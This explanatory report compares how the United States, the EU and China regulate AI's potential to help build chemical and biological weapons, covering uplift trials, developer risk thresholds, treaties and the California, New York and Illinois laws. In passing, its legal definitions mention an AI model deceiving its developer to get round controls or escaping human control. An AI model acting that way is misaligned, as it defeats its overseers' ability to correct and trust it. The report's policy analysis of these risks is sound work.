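# AI and chemical and biological weapons: why the rules differ in the United States, the European Union and China

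## How could AI help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and where can law intervene?

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxicity of a substance, and a biological weapon through a disease-causing organism or a toxin that an organism makes. Legal texts usually group the two with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. The United States, the European Union and China have different rules to address the possibility that AI models could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. Some of those rules apply to AI developers, but many others were written before chatbots existed and cover pathogens, toxic chemicals, DNA orders and exports.

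Lawmakers cannot simply keep AI away from biology and chemistry, because most of the work in both fields is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. In a podcast from the American research organisation RAND (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who leads work on AI and biology there, gave the example of a model that reasons well about biological systems. It can support research, diagnostics and teaching, but the same reasoning could help someone design something harmful.

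Chemical and biological weapons have so far been hard to make. Terrorists, lone attackers and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried biological attacks, with limited success. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, attributes this to the intrinsic complexity of building and using the weapons. Much of the policy debate is about whether AI removes that complexity, and for whom.

### Two kinds of model

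A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and biological AI models can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

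The main worry about language models is that a chatbot acting as a patient, knowledgeable tutor might enable more people to produce a weapon that experts already know how to make. Specialised models raise a different fear, that someone with real training could use them to design something worse than anything in nature or on a control list. Guerra adds that AI could also help a buyer get round the checks on dangerous materials.

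The two kinds of model also differ in who can build them, so a rule that fits one can easily miss the other. The most capable language models need enormous resources that few companies have. In biology, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a relatively lightweight model with good genomic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. This specialised branch includes models such as ESM3 and Evo 2, as well as the software that drug researchers turned towards toxic molecules in a 2022 experiment.

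### The evidence on uplift

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a laboratory stand-in. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, with firewalls blocking AI tools. The other 77 could also use the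 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous answers. Participants received training only in laboratory safety and, in a four-hour course before they were assigned to groups, in how to use language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a success rate a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

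The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a roughly 85% probability that the effect is positive. In cell culture, the task of keeping living cells healthy, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI users got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell over the weeks.

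Tests done on a computer show a far larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices who used language models to solve long biology problems were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better still. On one test of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions, leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

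Models that outscore virologists did little to help novices in the lab, and one explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on a joint review of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. The review looked at a part of the cloning task that a person can do entirely at a desk, choosing the right ingredients and method from a list. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

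According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong ingredients and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The higher figure somewhat overstates novices' ability, because people who got the desk work right may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and that part is the easiest for a developer to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

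SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the untaught internet users managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard. But about 19 in 20 participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, which gives some support to the opposing view.

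Planning an attack is a separate skill from laboratory work, and the public results on it are also modest. In a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, some with a model and some with a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. Some of the model-assisted plans earned marks for expert-level instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain, not the chemical or biological ones. It is also one of the few studies to test uplift for chemical weapons. The literature on uplift is overwhelmingly about biology, so there is little data to justify a chemical rule.

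### What developers report about 2026 models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. By November 2026, all three companies whose models it tested had released new flagships, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The public therefore depends largely on developers' own system cards, the reports they publish when they release a model, for information about current models.

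Anthropic assesses its models against two chemical and biological risk thresholds that it set itself. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the lower threshold (CB-1) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons, and the higher one (CB-2) covers models that could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic considers the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to offer limited help to people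 who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, though it states some uncertainty.

Anthropic bases its reasoning about experts partly on exercises with expert teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that an unaided team would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of what was new. Mowshowitz agrees that the result falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have been enough.

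That complaint matters for law because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR has asked the company to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent assessments.

The evidence is weakest on how much AI would help experts. In *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial stresses that it directly addressed only one scenario, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to staff, score and run responsibly. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that novice uplift, meaning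 how much AI helps novices, is the wrong measure for the worst outcomes, because experts will gain from AI first and matter more. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Its results cannot show whether a 2026 model would help a real attacker a lot or a little.

Some people do seem to try to misuse AI in this way. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). CBS News reported that the users were scientists (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This is a company's account of its own customers, and "could support" also describes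 a lot of legitimate research. Still, it suggests that regulators should think about trained people as well as novices.

### Where law can act

Guerra's team at RAND (2026) concluded that no single safeguard can stop a determined actor and proposed nine that work in layers. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one screens products and customers, three deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response, and two detect misuse. In legal terms, a rule can impose a duty on someone at six points: the model, the transfer of knowledge or software, the synthesis order, the material or equipment, the research project and the person's intent.

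The instruments differ in how strongly they bind people and how quickly they can change. A statute can set rules with legal consequences for everyone it covers, but legislatures write and amend statutes slowly. A licensing requirement prohibits an activity without official permission, which works when officials can examine cases one at a time. Governments can attach a funding condition to a grant quickly and with little controversy, but it binds only those who take the money. A voluntary code can change every few months, but a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation.

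At the **model** level, a developer can test for dangerous capabilities, filter answers and decide who gets access. Anthropic, for instance, offers Mythos 5.2, which has lighter biology safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. A statute works well here as long as the developers are few and large, but lawmakers need a way to identify them. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that pose systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, so that a duty applies, or the law presumes that it applies, once the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, in FLOP) passes a set figure. Testing methods change too fast for a statute, so codes tend to fill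 in the detail. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because a developer cannot recall them, so a duty that begins after release comes too late.

Export licensing has traditionally governed the **transfer** of knowledge or software. An exporter must apply for permission to send a listed item abroad, and a catch-all control extends this duty to unlisted items when the exporter knows, or hears from the authorities, that the buyer intends to use them for weapons. Licensing does little to control a file that anyone can download, because it depends on an identifiable recipient.

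Most laboratories that need a stretch of DNA order it from a company, and the **synthesis order** is one of the few points at which another party must handle a digital design before it becomes physical. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks the customer and the order before filling it, looking for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A voluntary code works badly if even a few suppliers don't join, because customers with something to hide will go to them. A funding condition can require publicly funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it doesn't bind private buyers. Only a statute can cover every seller, and it also has to cover the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory.

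**Materials and equipment** are physical and countable, so registration and licences suit them well, and many countries had such controls long before they worried about AI. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends better enforcement of these existing protections, among other measures for the AI era. However, licences that apply only to a list of named pathogens and chemicals don't cover new agents that have yet to be identified.

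A risky research project usually has a funder and a host institution, and both can demand a review before work starts. Funding conditions are the natural way to require one, but they don't cover privately funded work. Criminal law deals with intent. National offences of making or possessing chemical or biological weapons apply whatever tools the offender used, whereas a voluntary code won't stop someone who means to kill. But prosecutors need evidence of intent, which often appears late.

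### The treaty floor

Several of RAND's safeguards lose their effect if the United States acts alone. But the United States, China and every EU member state are parties to the two conventions that ban these weapons, and a Security Council resolution binds all members of the United Nations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, the ban already covers a new poison proposed by an AI model if someone makes it to hurt people.

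Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide most inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They range from substances with almost no use outside weapons to ones that industry handles in bulk. States must declare relevant facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. States rarely amend the schedules and first added chemicals to them in 2019, more than two decades after the convention took effect. A newly designed compound would fall under the convention's prohibition immediately, but it would not be on the schedules.

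The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bases its ban on purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It now relies on annual exchanges of information, a small support office in Geneva and the right of states to complain to the Security Council. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes norms of this kind as poorly suited to the problems that AI raises, since states agreed on them before the technology existed. That criticism is fair when applied to detection, but the convention's definition of what is banned still works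 fairly well.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention bind states, so a company that publishes an AI model, or a student who misuses one, has no obligations under either. Each convention requires its parties to prohibit the banned activities on their own territory, and the chemical convention expressly requires criminal laws that also apply to a state's nationals abroad. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state, including those outside the conventions, to prohibit private actors by law from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to keep effective controls over related materials, including security, border and export controls.

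The resolution leaves the form of those laws to each state's national procedures. A Security Council committee collects reports and helps arrange assistance, but it does not punish states with weak laws. None of the three texts mentions AI models, requires screening of DNA orders or specifies whether governments should use a statute, a licence or a grant condition. A state can meet its treaty obligations with a criminal offence, a list of controlled pathogens and an export regime, without regulating AI developers.

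## Is it true that only the United States has chemical and biological AI rules?

The idea goes back to *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a review of American, European and Chinese AI rules as they stood in May 2024. In the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research organisation, wrote that the EU and China had "no specific binding requirements" for developing AI models that could help someone make CBRN weapons. The United States had an executive order with several sections on the subject.

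That was a fair description in May 2024, but the shorter claim that only the United States has rules omits that Convergence Analysis also called the American measures "largely non-binding and exploratory" and thought that no government was doing nearly enough. The review is now out of date, as Convergence Analysis warned it would be. President Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, and both the EU and China have since published texts that name these risks.

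### What Executive Order 14110 asked of companies

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can apply to private companies only where a statute already gives the government power over them. This one applied mainly to government rather than the private sector, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

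The part of the order that applied to companies depended on a new legal term, the "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, and the other two were powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control. Models with safeguards still met the definition, so a company could not avoid it by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous questions.

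Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information on these models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports from industry. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The definition of these models mentioned chemical weapons, but this list of tests did not.

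The order let the Commerce Department decide which models were large enough to report, and set two compute thresholds to apply until it did. One was 10^26 operations for any model, and the other was 10^23, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A protein model hardly fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since its training data and uses are narrow, so the lower threshold brought such models under the reporting requirement. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, at least one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was already at six times that threshold.

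Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of any large training run they had carried out or planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and acknowledged that the minimum computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The proposed rule covered only the 10^26 threshold, and Commerce said it would cover biological models in a separate survey.

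The binding duty was only to report. Developers could release a model without permission, however badly the tests had gone. The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for biological risk had no results to report. The legal basis helps to explain why the duty was so limited. Commerce used a power to study whether American industry can support national defence, which does not allow it to license or ban models. To use this power, the department had to argue that it needed the information partly because the armed forces would rely on these models, and partly because adversaries might use them to develop weapons.

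### What it asked of agencies

The instructions to agencies were much longer. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the order addressed biological weapons in its sections on testing AI capabilities, company reporting and security reviews of federal data, as well as in a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET took this as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major AI safety concern.

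Most of this work was meant to find out what rules the country needed. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models' outputs amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and to develop guardrails against them. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. It then had to advise the president on regulating the training, release and use of the relevant models. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could raise or lower biosecurity risks and whether training AI on the government's own pathogen data might be dangerous.

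The DNA provisions went further. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require researchers, as a condition of funding, to buy from suppliers that follow the framework. That condition might have mattered more to a university laboratory than anything else in the order, although it regulated DNA purchases rather than AI models.

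### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it along with other Biden orders and memoranda, 78 in all. The document's opening explanation is about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and the burden of regulation, and AI appears only in the title of the revoked order. The revocation therefore does not show that the administration had considered AI's biological risk and judged it to be small.

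The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers. It also removed part of the legal basis for the proposed Commerce rule, which cited the order as one of its authorities. But it did not automatically undo work that agencies had already finished. Trump told two senior advisers to review that work and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.

Some of it therefore lasted. The science office published its DNA screening framework in April 2024, and it was still in place in May 2025, when Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, also continued, later under a new name. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists the institute among the initiatives Trump kept. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*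 (2025) covers the subject Biden had wanted them to study.

No new federal duty to report biological test results replaced the old one. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participation is voluntary, and the scheme covers models based on their cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would apparently not be covered.

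### A three-part test

People use the word "rule" for anything from a statute to a statement of principles. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) similarly complains that governments and companies use "AI regulation" to describe very different things. Three questions make it fairer to compare the United States, the European Union and China.

1. **Does the rule bind?** A binding rule is one whose breach has a legal consequence. Guidance and voluntary codes fail here, even if every company follows them.
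2. **Does it name chemical or biological risk?** A general duty to make AI safe might cover weapons, but a developer could reasonably wonder whether it has to test for them.
3. **Does it apply to the AI model?** The criminal offence of making a nerve agent is binding and very specific, but it places no duty on the company whose model gave the advice.

| | Does it bind? | Does it name the risk? | Does it apply to the model? |
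|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 2024** | Yes, large developers had to report | Yes, as CBRN weapons | Yes, above the compute thresholds |
| **United States, late 2026** | Federal review is voluntary, but California's law binds | Federal review centres on cyber, but California's law names CBRN weapons | Yes, at both levels |
| **EU, 2024** | Not yet, as duties on models began in August 2025 | Only in a recital | Yes, to general-purpose models |
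| **EU, late 2026** | The AI Act binds, but its Code of Practice is voluntary | Yes, in a recital and in the Code | Yes, to general-purpose models |
| **China, 2024** | The regulations bind, but Framework 1.0 does not | Yes, in Framework 1.0 and in one version of a standard | Framework 1.0 does, while the regulations mainly cover services |
| **China, late 2026** | The regulations bind, but Framework 2.0 does not | Yes, in Framework 2.0 | Framework 2.0 does, while the regulations mainly cover services |

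The United States passed all three parts of the test in 2024, although the duty it imposed required little of anyone. It still passes in late 2026, but only because of state law.

The European result depends on how strictly one reads the second question. In 2024 Convergence Analysis quoted a recital of the AI Act that names CBRN risks and mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties themselves. The binding articles refer only to systemic risk, and the Code of Practice specifies that this includes CBRN. Requiring the binding articles themselves to name CBRN seems too strict, because the recital and the Code both explain what the binding duty means.

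China's texts have no such link. Convergence Analysis found nothing about CBRN in the country's three most important AI regulations. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, most of them from 2023 or later, and found more Chinese concern about CBRN than those regulations suggest. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee included the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a version of its AI safety standard, then removed the passage in a later draft. A state-linked think tank also tested models for output about hazardous chemicals. It classed this output as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order was about how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. In September 2024 the standards committee also published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that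 AI could help non-experts design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its successor, Framework 2.0, also lists this risk, but neither version is legally binding.

The UK and South Korea also lack binding AI rules that name chemical or biological weapons. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the UK's 2023 approach to AI contains no legally binding requirements, although a British government institute tests models for chemical and biological risks with the developers' cooperation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, legally requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks, but it does not name chemical or biological weapons.

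### Three meanings of absence

The claim that a country has no rules on AI and these weapons can mean that **no rule exists**. American federal law, for example, has no rule on reporting biological test results, and only new legislation or a new order can change that.

It can also mean that **a rule exists but is not binding**, as with China's Framework 2.0. In such cases, officials have already identified the danger but still have to decide whether to enforce anything. Companies may follow the rule anyway, so some may already test for the risk.

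**A binding rule may not cover the relevant models**, and this is the easiest case to overlook. Evo 2, a biological model released in February 2025, took 2.25×10^24 operations to train, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. That is more than 22 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. Even if the order had survived, the permanent rule that Commerce proposed would not have covered Evo 2, because its training used only about a fortieth of the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

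## What must AI developers do under United States law?

No federal statute or regulation in force appears to require AI developers to test their models for chemical or biological risk. The binding duties come from three states. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its main requirements until 2028. All three laws name chemical and biological weapons, but none lets officials block the release of a dangerous model.

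### What the federal government asks for

In July 2025, six months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan is a list of policies for federal agencies, so it places no duty on companies. Its biosecurity section mostly covers synthetic DNA but also calls for the government to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks. Another section calls for officials to evaluate the most capable models for such risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, working with the models' developers.

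The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does that work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards and measurements and cannot license or fine AI developers. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute, it listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI should concentrate on. Government testers can work with colleagues who have classified knowledge of weapons, which most companies lack. But developers give CAISI access under voluntary agreements, and it cannot stop a release if a test goes badly.

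The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord covers biological and chemical risks, whereas the voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026 selects models based on their cyber capabilities.

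The accord is not a law. It does not appoint a common auditor, prescribe a test or specify a result that should stop a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

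Federal law can still affect a developer's testing indirectly. A government customer can require tests in a contract, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety. Neither creates a general duty to look for biological or chemical dangers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

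### One template, three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law.

New York also softened its bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed changes with the legislature that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), align the act with California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* put the original bill's maximum fines at $10 million for a first offence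 and $30 million for later ones. Both fell to a tenth of those amounts. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define their main terms almost identically. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

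A start-up with plenty of investment but few customers could therefore train a model as capable as any and have far fewer legal duties. It would have to publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even these duties are only weakly enforceable, because the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

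The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers chemical and biological weapons. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

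The definition leaves out small attacks, such as a plan to poison one family. It also leaves out information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially the same form, which is close to the idea of uplift. Other foundation models don't count as a source, so a company can't excuse its chatbot's answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

None of the laws defines "expert-level assistance". The phrase could cover any model that gives a beginner expert advice, which is roughly Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, or only a model that can stand in for an expert, as in CB-2. Anthropic places several of its models above CB-1 and none above CB-2, so whether the phrase covers those models depends on the reading. For now, each company chooses between the readings when it sets its thresholds.

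### What companies must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

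A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card is enough if it contains the same information. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why.

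Other information goes to officials in confidence. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident". The term covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
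- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The laws differ mainly in deadlines, filings and checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
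| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Statement to file before operating** | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

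The statement required by New York and Illinois is the closest thing to a licence in any of these laws. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing one, and late filers risk a further penalty of $1,000 a day. But the statement covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can file it without having tested its model. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state's requirements could grow without another vote by the legislature.

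California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. New York's act has no such section.

The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

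### Following a framework or limiting the risk

A duty to publish and follow a framework makes a company's own promises enforceable. Under such a duty, the state can fine a company for releasing a model above a certain biological threshold without particular safeguards only if the company's framework rules that out.

If the law required developers to keep risk below a set level, legislators or a regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable. A company whose model exceeded the limit would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model, even if its own policy allowed the release. American drug law works similarly, since a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have moved California in this direction by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical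 harm.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which companies disclose risks and investors judge for themselves. Disclosure suits weapons risks less well because investors bear the losses from their own choices, whereas the victims of a biological attack have no say in whether a company releases its model.

However, setting a limit on uplift requires a way to measure it, and the evidence is still too thin to provide a good one. A legislature that set a limit today would be guessing. Companies are guessing too, but a published framework at least lets outsiders see what limit a company has chosen.

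### A worked example

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer tests an unreleased model and concludes that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

**A company that gets a dangerous test result does not have to tell anyone immediately.** The deadlines of 15 days, 72 hours and 24 hours apply only to critical safety incidents, and a dangerous test result is not one. The company could share the result with CAISI, but no federal rule requires it to.

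**The developer must then do whatever its own framework requires.** That might mean stronger filters, a second opinion from outside evaluators or a decision by senior managers. California and New York set no timetable for these steps beyond the one in the framework. If employees are already using the model, the developer must cover any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use in its next regular summary to each state.

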